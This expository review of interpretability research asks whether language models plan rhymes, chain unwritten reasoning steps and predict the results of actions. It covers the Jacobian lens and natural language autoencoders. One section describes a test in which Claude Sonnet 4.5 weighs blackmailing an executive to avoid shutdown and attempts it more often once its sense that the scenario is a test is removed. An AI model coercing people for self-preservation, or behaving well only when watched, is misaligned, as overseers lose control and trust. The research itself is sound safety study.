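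Patching uses activations that the model produced itself, but patching one token can miss information stored elsewhere. In Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model performed well when it could attend to either one and failed only when it could attend to neither. A negative result at the line break in Qwen or Llama therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on that token, but the model could still have a plan. Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word of the first line in Haiku, so Haiku may store its target there as well as at the line break. Ma and Rui's patching prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so their experiments could not show whether a plan would have shaped those words.

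Probes provide the weakest evidence. They can read rhyme information from the activations of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B at the line break, but changing the activations there has almost no effect. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mismatch in stories. A probe could often predict which animal Llama-3 8B would introduce in its next sentence, with scores of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. But when they replaced the activations at that point with those from a prompt that led to a second animal, the model introduced the second animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

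### What would decide between them

To test whether a model plans its rhymes, researchers could block its attention to the end of a couplet's first line, including the line break, while it writes the first half of the second line, and then restore it. If the model normally uses that information only near the end of the second line, it should rhyme as well as before, and the wording should lead up to the rhyme just as naturally. If it normally writes towards a rhyme from the start, its early words should suit the rhyme less well.

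Researchers could also use Maar and colleagues' fill-in test to find how far ahead the preparation begins, by cutting the last two, three or four words instead of one. Running the test on the same models and couplets that Hanna and Ameisen used would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different measures.

Researchers also need to distinguish between choosing a word in advance and choosing only its rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. They changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme sounds. Many open models may therefore carry forward only the rhyme sound, whereas Haiku had features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" themselves.

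All these open models have 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show how common planning is in the strongest current models. Size alone doesn't determine the mechanism, since Llama-3.1-70B uses the line break less than the smaller Gemma-3-27B. Training may matter too. In basic training, a model that fails to foresee "accountant" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may create more pressure to plan. Researchers have also run rhyme tests with two other tools for reading activations, the J-space and natural language autoencoders, which the next section describes.

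### A target is not yet a prediction

On the five-step scale, claim 2 is well supported for "rabbit" in Haiku and for short phrases such as "an accountant" in Qwen-3, but uncertain for whole lines of verse in open models. None of these experiments establishes claim 3, which requires the model to represent a result that changes with the action being considered.

The model derived the target "rabbit" from the first line, and nothing suggests that this target depended on which word the model was considering next. Its influence ran backwards, from the line's ending to "like", as in the Sokoban network's backward paths and the inverse mapping of control engineering. To predict forwards, the model would have to start from the candidate words and represent, before choosing between them, that "like" leads towards "rabbit" and "a powerful" towards "habit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were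 both active at the line break, but as far as the experiment shows, they represented two possible targets, not the predicted results of two possible next words.

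## Can a language model work through steps it never writes?

In a rollout, the network has to compute intermediate results and use each one to work out the next, not just have a target such as "rabbit". The simplest way to test a language model for this is to ask it a question that takes two steps to answer and have it write only the answer. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning, where each hop leads from one fact to another.

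### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since many texts mention both. Lindsey and colleagues found that "Texas" features became active before the model answered. When they suppressed these features and put in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not produce.

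In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) treat this experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation of a network. The features came from a transcoder, which only approximates the model, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the model itself. If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed as predicted.

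The experiment doesn't show how often models take both steps. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers copied a model's activations into a separate prompt designed to draw out what they represent. The model had formed a representation of the middle item, as with Texas, on some questions but not on those that allowed a shortcut. Without the shortcuts, performance fell to little more than a third of its former level. Another study found that models often did arithmetic as if the order of operations didn't matter. They succeeded on problems in a fixed format but failed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

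Biran and colleagues, whose work Pan and colleagues discuss, found that models often failed because they identified the middle item too late, in layers beyond those that could use it. Copying the late activations back into an earlier layer and rerunning the rest of the network corrected some of these errors. In those cases, the model had evidently completed the first step, and the second step depended on its result. Llama 2 models often recalled the middle item but still failed to apply it. These models are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

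### What the Jacobian lens computes

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which describes a method for reading such intermediate results as words. The researchers call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lens measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, now or later. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ and token position t, and let h(final, t′) be those in the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which the second changes with the first. The researchers average it over many positions in a thousand prompts:

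J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

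The lens averages effects across prompts, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a change in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another. The average is zero, so the lens ignores that direction. If another direction raises the score by 1 in both prompts, the lens keeps it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives the more general result that the lens favours directions whose influence grows through the later layers or persists across tokens, and whose effects are similar from one context to another. A representation that the model uses in only one kind of context could therefore be hard to detect with the lens.

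An older method, the logit lens, omits J(ℓ) and applies the last steps directly to an earlier layer. It assumes all layers represent words in the same way. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens with the J-lens on the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shifts to words such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

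Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. In the middle layers, about 25 are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small shared store that many specialised systems can access.

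### Swapping an unwritten word

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens reads by measuring how strongly an activation pointed along each of two words' directions, then exchanging the two amounts. For example, an activation with 3 units of "soccer" and none of "rugby" would end up with no "soccer" and 3 units of "rugby", while the rest of the activation would stay the same.

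Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". This alone is unsurprising, because they built the lens to find directions that affect what the model says.

The researchers also derived a second representation of each concept without the lens. They recorded the model's activation just before it responded to a request to tell them about the concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside part, scaled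 to the same strength.

The sport was the answer itself, so that experiment had no intermediate step, but the next one did. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". "Spider" appears in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate item changed the answer to match in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

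But the direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly, without a second step. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the middle item or the answer at different depths. Swapping the middle item took effect about 17 per cent earlier, as one would expect if the model uses "ant" to work out "6".

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, considers a related possibility in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. A model might get "Paris" by adding a representation of general "Frenchness" to one of "capital city", without first identifying France. Nanda thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely. He also reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but on some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as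 well as swapping the middle item. The evidence against the "Frenchness" explanation may be weaker in that model, or for those questions.

If a model holds an intermediate result in a form that many computations can use, swapping that result for another should change the answers to several questions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about France and swapped its internal representation of "France" for that of "China" in the same way each time. The capital became Beijing, the language Chinese and the continent Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, adds that the currency became the yuan. Separate memorised links from France to Paris, French and Europe would not explain why the same change redirects all of them correctly.

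The effect was less reliable when the researchers tested it more widely, on countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Swaps of number words failed especially often. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them don't match the directions for the corresponding words.

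Another swap concerns rhyme planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light". Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the planned word but kept the rhyme sound, and the word before it changed from "coming" to "morning" to fit. This is evidence for claim 2, though from a single couplet.

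### A chain of three results

Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing any working. In the lens, 21 first reached the top of the ranking about 71 per cent of the way through the layers. 42 followed roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues used activation patching to confirm that each number mattered at about the depth where it had topped the ranking. According to Nanda's review, representations derived without the lens gave the same order, which makes it less likely that the lens created the pattern.

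These results form a chain, as in a rollout, so the experiment shows that a language model can chain results within one forward pass, as claim 4 requires. It does not establish claim 3, because 21 is not a state that would follow from an action by the model, and the prompt dictates every operation, leaving the model no alternatives to compare. The "spider" result also shows chaining but does not establish claim 3, because the model infers "spider" from a description and not from an action.

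The researchers also tested a simple decision. They showed the model a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to repeat its choice or switch, answering with one letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the model answered, and swapping the two strategies reversed its choice. The model evidently settled on a strategy before turning it into a letter. But it could have done this with a simple rule such as "switch after a bad outcome", without predicting what A or B would bring.

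### Mental arithmetic while copying

In all these tasks, the hidden step leads to something the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues also gave models a mental task unrelated to their output. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, along with words such as "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery". The model still copied the sentence correctly.

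They then asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same point in "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. In the last few layers it showed "edly", the end of the word the model was copying.

This resembles motor imagery. Someone asked to imagine tapping a finger represents the tap while the finger stays still, and Sonnet 4.5 represented "seven" on request while it wrote something else. The lens identifies the direction that would normally help the model output "seven", so the unwritten number shares at least part of its representation with the written one. Similarly, classifiers trained on brain activity during real taps could partly identify imagined ones.

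The model also does not seem to need a separate mechanism to keep it from writing the word. The number is present in the middle layers, while the last layers represent the next token to be written. Recordings from the motor cortex suggested a similar arrangement for imagined movements. The comparison is limited, however, because a person who imagines a tap rehearses a possible action, while the model was doing a sum. The task did not require it to predict what would follow if it wrote "seven".

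Another objection is that the instruction simply put the topic into the model's activations, which is a serious problem for the citrus example. A concept almost never appeared in the lens when the researchers gave no instruction about it, but mentioning it could have nearly as strong an effect as asking the model to focus on it. Telling the model to ignore a concept also made it appear, though less often than telling it to focus. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

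The arithmetic is harder to explain as repetition of the prompt, which contained neither "nine" nor "seven". The readings alone do not show that the model used "nine" to reach "seven", but the two appear in the right order, and the longer sum provides causal evidence that models can calculate this way.

### Removing the J-space

If multi-step reasoning depends on the J-space, removing the J-space's contents should impair that reasoning more than other abilities. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active word directions from the activations in a band of layers. They kept the directions for words already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion would not simply prevent the model from giving its answer.

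When the deletion covered the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and it could classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. *J-Space* notes that stronger deletions, or deletions in later layers, can also damage coherence, so the two kinds of ability are not completely separate.

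On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, deleting the J-space lowered the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers infer that the written steps held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its J-space.

The experiment also shows that a lot of computation does not pass through the J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage with the swap in place, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

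In another test, the model continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, although no number appeared in the lens. When asked how many characters a line contained, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model had used the line's length in both tasks, but only reporting it depended on the J-space. The model might also compute a well-practised prediction outside the J-space, so the absence of a predicted outcome from the lens would be weak evidence that the model had not computed it.

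### Turning an activation into English

The J-lens returns single words and does not show how they are related. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", for instance, does not say which of them the model inferred from which. Two months earlier, in May 2026, Anthropic had published a method that produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of a language model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to rebuild h. The researchers train the pair to minimise the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

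L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

AR stands for the reconstructor. They compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄, which gives the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstructor gave an error of 3, the fraction would be 0.7. A fraction of 1 would mean perfect reconstruction. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied reached 0.6 to 0.8.

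The loss does not require z to be readable or true. To get readable English, the researchers first trained the verbaliser to produce summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, they penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

The researchers tried the method on Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. The description at the line break included a plan to end on "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They then passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. When they added the difference with enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger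 was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not survive reconstruction intact. The result supports the earlier finding about "rabbit" with a different method and a newer model. But adding "mouse" is steering, which could create a plan as well as change an existing one. Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about another edit, in which the researchers changed the description of which answers would earn a reward. They suggest that the model might have responded to the added content much as it would to a new instruction in the prompt.

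The same description of the line break included details that are not in the couplet, such as a header reading "Foolish poetry!" and a line about painting in a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these confabulations and find that the false details usually fit the general theme. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers read for themes and check important findings by other means.

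### What good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld argue that if the reconstructor can rebuild an activation well from a description, the description identifies the activation but may not explain it. In the Dallas example, a verbaliser might write "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both phrases pick out Texas, but only the first indicates how the model reached it. If both led to equally good reconstructions, the loss could not favour the more informative one. A false statement about what the activation does could score just as well if it still identified the same activation.

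Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims about the text from a description usually increased reconstruction error more than removing false ones. But the effect was noisy, and the rate of invented claims did not fall as training continued. The researchers tested only claims about the text, which a reader can check, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

Two studies of released autoencoders measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation. It selected the right description in all 320 comparisons when the alternative came from another conversation. When the alternative differed from the original by one false claim, it selected the original only 60.2 per cent of the time (standard error 6.7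 percentage points), which may be no better than guessing.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen-2.5-7B activations with false ones. Reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 claims tested. This is a minimum, because the test also missed much of the information that Dingeto knew the activations contained. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected reconstruction, but hiding its main content words ruined it. Reconstruction seems to depend much more on the general subject than on the details.

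A verbaliser and a reconstructor trained together could also develop a private code in which a false phrase reliably stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial systems. In the released autoencoder that Denamganaï examined, having an unrelated model rewrite the description did little harm, which suggests the pair was using ordinary English.

These results matter for the study of unwritten steps because an intermediate result is often a specific detail. A description could correctly mention "multi-step arithmetic" but give the wrong number in place of 21. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) more directly tested the use of descriptions to study unwritten steps. They had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems without writing any working, and took a description of its activations just before the answer. Another model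 then judged whether the description mentioned a plausible method, such as a particular formula.

Scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about the method may help reconstruction less than other information, so further training displaces it. The scores also need caution because the verbaliser is itself a language model and could guess a plausible method from the type of problem, even if the model used a different one.

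The descriptions can still be informative despite these criticisms. Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The activations therefore held information that the model did not use when asked directly. Rewarding the verbaliser for true claims and penalising it for false ones at the end of training also made its checkable claims considerably more accurate.

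### A bias towards what has a name

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. It shows "prompt injection", for example, as two separate words. Autoencoders can describe more complicated ideas, but their output must fit into a short English text, and most read only one layer. Bazzani and Mossing found that a version with access to many layers recovered some information that the single-layer version missed.

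The two tools may also detect different things. In a forum post, Viswanath reports injecting concepts into the part of a model's activations outside the J-space. The model denied noticing them, although an autoencoder could identify them. This was one person's informal test, but the result fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the model's reports depend mainly on the J-space.

Outsiders can check much of this work because Anthropic has released code for both methods, along with autoencoders for several open models. So far they have repeated more of the J-lens findings than those from the other method. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce false positives. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have as rich a J-space as the large ones they studied.

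The bias towards words could hide the content most relevant to covert simulation. The Sokoban network stored its planned path as numbers on a map of the board. A language model might likewise represent the predicted result of an action as an arrangement of objects or a pattern of numbers that no single word describes. The J-lens would probably miss such a prediction, and an autoencoder might reveal only its general subject.

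## Do language models predict what their actions will lead to?

To predict the outcome of an action, a model has to represent what would follow before it acts, as claim 3 requires. For a language model, the action might be a move in a game, a step in a written plan or a command sent to a computer. After reading a list of moves, a model may also work out where the pieces now stand. This simpler ability is easy to mistake for prediction, but it only covers the effects of past moves.

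### Keeping track of a world

The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites it as evidence that a model can develop a representation of a world by learning to predict the next token. A list of moves doesn't show the board, so a model that represents the board must have used some knowledge of how moves change it. But the model can apply that knowledge after each move has appeared in the text. Its representation of the current board is therefore evidence that it tracks the state of the game, but doesn't show that it also works out the boards that its possible next moves would produce.

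*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looked for information about the present and the future in two open seven-billion-parameter models. The researchers used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges piles of blocks one block at a time. The prompt gave the starting piles, the goal and the steps so far, and the model filled in the next block to pick up or the place to put it. After extra training, the models solved 61 and 63 per cent of the hardest puzzles, which took six steps. The researchers then analysed 400 puzzles that the models had solved.

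One set of probes read the current arrangement of the blocks, less accurately at later steps. Another set read future steps. At step one, a probe could identify the answer to step six with 0.51 accuracy, and its accuracy rose as that step came nearer. However, the prompt contains the goal, and the last step often puts a block where the goal shows it. A probe could therefore partly predict the last step from the goal, even if the model hadn't planned the steps in between.

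Men and colleagues also hid the blocks named in all earlier steps from the model's attention, then restored one step at a time. In one case, restoring step two raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They concluded that the model had prepared at step two for later decisions. But the text of step two also identifies a block that has already moved, which would help the model at step six even if it had prepared nothing. The study therefore shows that the models represent present states and, less securely, later actions. It does not show that they predict an action's result, because no probe read the arrangement that an unwritten step would produce.

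### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) come closer to showing a transition in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a small transformer, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. The prompt listed the connections between nodes, followed by the goal and the root, and the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

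In a smaller tree with the connections 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5 and 3→6, suppose the path starts at node 1 and the goal is node 5. The first layer stores the start of each connection alongside its end, and copies the goal to the position where the model will write its next token. The second layer looks up the connection that ends in 5 and retrieves 2. The third looks up the connection that ends in 2 and retrieves 1, which is the path's current node, so the next node must be 2. With six layers, the model can do up to five such look-ups.

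To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of each layer's attention head with its output on a different tree. They chose trees with the same node at the relevant distance above the goal, so the replacement should make no difference if the head carries only that node. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept almost all its accuracy. For longer paths, it built several pieces of the path in parallel and joined them. It stored these pieces at tokens that had no other remaining use, such as commas. Disrupting the stored pieces had a large effect on longer paths but little or no effect on paths of up to five steps.

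The model therefore chains intermediate results within one forward pass, but backwards from the goal, as the backward kernels do in Sokoban. In a tree, only one connection leads into each node, so the model never has to choose between paths as it works back from the goal. The prompt also includes every connection, so the model can look up each transition without having to learn it.

The model also has a cruder mechanism that looks ahead, which helps when the goal is too far away to reach by climbing. A node with no onward connections is a dead end unless it is the goal, so the last two layers favour neighbouring nodes that lead somewhere. For every connection except those leaving the current node, these layers raise the score of the node where it starts and lower the score of the node where it ends. When the path is at node 1, this raises node 2's score twice and node 3's once, and lowers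 the scores of nodes 4, 5 and 6. If node 3 were a dead end, its score would not be raised.

By the last layer, probes could identify the available next nodes and the dead ends with scores of 98 and 96 out of 100. So the model represents something about where each possible step would lead, and this differs between the options. This supports a modest form of claim 3, although the prediction covers only one property, one step ahead, and the evidence comes from probes and the heads' weights. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether large models trained on ordinary language use similar mechanisms.

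### Routes the model does not take

To compare alternatives, a model has to represent an option it does not choose. *Internal Planning in Language Models* looked for such options using graphs with two correct routes from start to goal and one incorrect decoy. The routes had no intermediate nodes in common. The researchers trained small models to write a correct route, then compressed the activations from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes. They compressed each route in the same way and measured the mutual information between the codes:

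I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

This is zero when the codes are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other.

When a model had written one correct route, its earlier activations held more information about the other correct route than about the decoy. On short routes, the ratio between the two amounts was 7.60 for models trained in the usual way and 6.29 for models trained to predict several tokens at once. On long routes, it fell to 1.45 and 1.82, respectively. The models had evidently kept some information about a valid route they did not use.

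They may not have compared the two routes, however. The same study found that, on short routes, the prompt activations held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which the researchers suggest may come from working backwards from the goal. A model that works this way could come across both correct routes and never reach the decoy, so it would retain more about the unused route than about the decoy without comparing the two correct routes.

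The two correct routes were also equally long, so neither was better by that measure. A graph with a short route and a long one would be more informative, particularly if researchers could change the activations to represent the unused route as shorter and see whether the model switched to it. The study measures average relationships across many prompts and does not intervene on either route. It supports claim 1 for an alternative route but does not settle claim 5.

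These models also prepared further ahead than models trained on an artificial grammar. In the grammar models, information about later decisions dropped to about a fifth of its initial level after ten tokens. So a model that shows no look-ahead in ordinary prose might still look ahead in a task that rewards it.

### Before a choice about blackmail

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers also applied the Jacobian lens to a choice with less exact results than actions in games and graphs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario that tests whether it will resort to blackmail. The model plays an assistant with access to a company's email, and the emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day.

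While the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and the beginning of "blackmail". When it read the announcement of the shutdown, the lens showed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model began to write, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers conclude that before the model wrote anything, it had identified the opportunity for blackmail, interpreted the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considered coercion.

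The readings support the first two parts of this conclusion better than the third. "Leverage" describes how someone could use the information about the affair, and "threat" describes what the shutdown means for the assistant. Neither word describes what would happen if the assistant sent a threatening email. In a rollout, the model would represent that the executive might give in or might report the threat, and that doing nothing would lead to a different result. "Shutdown" names the likely result of doing nothing, but an email had already announced it. The order of the words isn't evidence of a rollout either, because it follows the order of the emails.

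"Solution" is the most suggestive word because it could mean that the model expected coercion to work, but the lens doesn't show which option, if any, the word refers to. The model has also read many stories in which an email like this leads to blackmail, so the same words could appear because it recognises the kind of story it is in.

The researchers also removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from the activations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's recognition that the scenario was artificial therefore influenced what it did. It may have predicted that threatening a fictional executive would achieve nothing, or it may equally have learned a tendency to behave well in tests. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations,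 because removing the directions changed the model's view of the whole situation. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on ethical grounds.

Another example in the same work comes closer to showing that a model represents consequences. A user says they took a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and their pain is gone. When the dose was 1,000 mg, the lens showed "safe" before the user had finished the message. When it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING". The lens output changes with the dose, as a predicted result should. But the action was the user's rather than the model's and had already happened, and a learned association between large doses and danger would produce the same words.

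### Agents that write their predictions

Developers have begun to train language-model agents to predict consequences explicitly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that takes the history of an interaction and the agent's next action, then writes what the agent would observe, such as the error message from a program that runs out of memory. The model is an emulator in Grush's sense, but its predictions are text.

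Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a single model both to predict and to act. Before each action, the model writes a short prediction of what will happen if it follows its current plan, along with an estimate of its chance of success. "Internalizing" means that the ability to predict is in the same weights as the ability to act, so the agent needs no separate simulator or network for estimating value. This is not covert simulation, because the predictions are visible.

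The method also shows how an agent can appear to predict without doing so. When Zhang and colleagues used only the later stages of training to teach the format, the model wrote plausible forecasts that were often wrong. They therefore added an earlier stage, in which the model learned from many task records with summaries of what happened next. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded forecasts whose key points later came true, and they scored each estimate of success with

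R = I − (q − I)²

where q is the estimate and I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that writes 0.8 earns 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails, so overconfidence is costly. The forecast concerns only the current plan, so the agent can be accurate without comparing that plan with another.

In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to design molecules. Their agent writes predicted scores for each molecule before an outside program evaluates it, and part of the agent's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. They argue that learning to predict should also improve the agent's proposals, because the same activations produce both the predictions and the proposals. If they are right, some of the predictive knowledge may influence the agent's choices without passing through the written scores.

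*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) offers a better place to look for predictions that influence actions. Its agents first learn to predict the next state, such as the error a website shows after someone enters an invalid date. The same weights are then trained to choose actions, and the method does not rely on predictions for planning when the agents act. Training has given the agents a forward mapping from actions to outcomes, which they might use silently. But learning to predict could also have simply improved their rules for choosing actions, much as background planning improves a policy that runs no simulation when it acts.

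### Changing one predicted outcome

To apply the corridor test to a language model, researchers would change the outcome the model predicts for one option, without changing the option itself, and see whether the model's choice changes. No published experiment seems to have done this.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid in which it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. A model can therefore choose a move that it is able to say will fail. But they asked the question in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked.

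Okcu and colleagues also edited activations while the model was reasoning, but they targeted the action. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Copying in all the activations from the last 12 reasoning tokens of another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. Even a perfect success rate would not have shown whether the model predicts what its moves will lead to, just as steering the corridor agent towards "left" does not.

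Researchers could test whether a model predicts the results of its actions by having it choose between two levers. The prompt would state that the red lever opens an oak chest and the blue lever an iron one, and that the oak chest holds silver and the iron chest bronze. Suppose the model, asked to get the most valuable prize, pulls the red lever. Researchers would then find the activations that represent bronze as the result of pulling the blue lever and, just before the model chooses, change them to represent gold. If the model compares predicted results, it should now pull the blue lever.

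Reversing the goal would be a strong check. When asked for the least valuable prize, the unedited model pulls the blue lever, and the same edit should make it switch to red. An edit that merely pushed the model towards "blue" would favour blue under both goals. Under the original goal, changing the red lever's result from silver to gold should not change which lever the model pulls. The edited model should still be able to say which chest each lever opens. Metals are better than numbers of coins because swaps of number words in the J-space often failed.

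The hardest part would be finding the prediction. "Bronze" might appear in the lens because the model has stored the contents of the iron chest, without having connected them to the blue lever. Changing the activations where the prompt describes the chest would amount to changing a fact in the prompt, and any model given the altered fact would choose differently. Researchers could address this by training a probe on cases where the player has already pulled a lever and received a prize, then applying it before the choice, much as Imai and colleagues applied a classifier trained on real taps to imagined ones.

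If the model's choice followed the edit under both goals, this would be good evidence for claim 3 and for a comparison one step ahead. Testing claim 4 would require a longer puzzle, in which the first prize gives access to a second. If the choice did not follow the edit, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might hold the same prediction in several places.

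## How much can be computed between written words?

The lever test needs only one prediction per lever, and a model could compute both at the same time. In a longer rollout, the network has to finish predicting each state before it can start on the next. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to do this before it writes a token, which limits how long an unwritten rollout can be.

### Why long chains pass through the text

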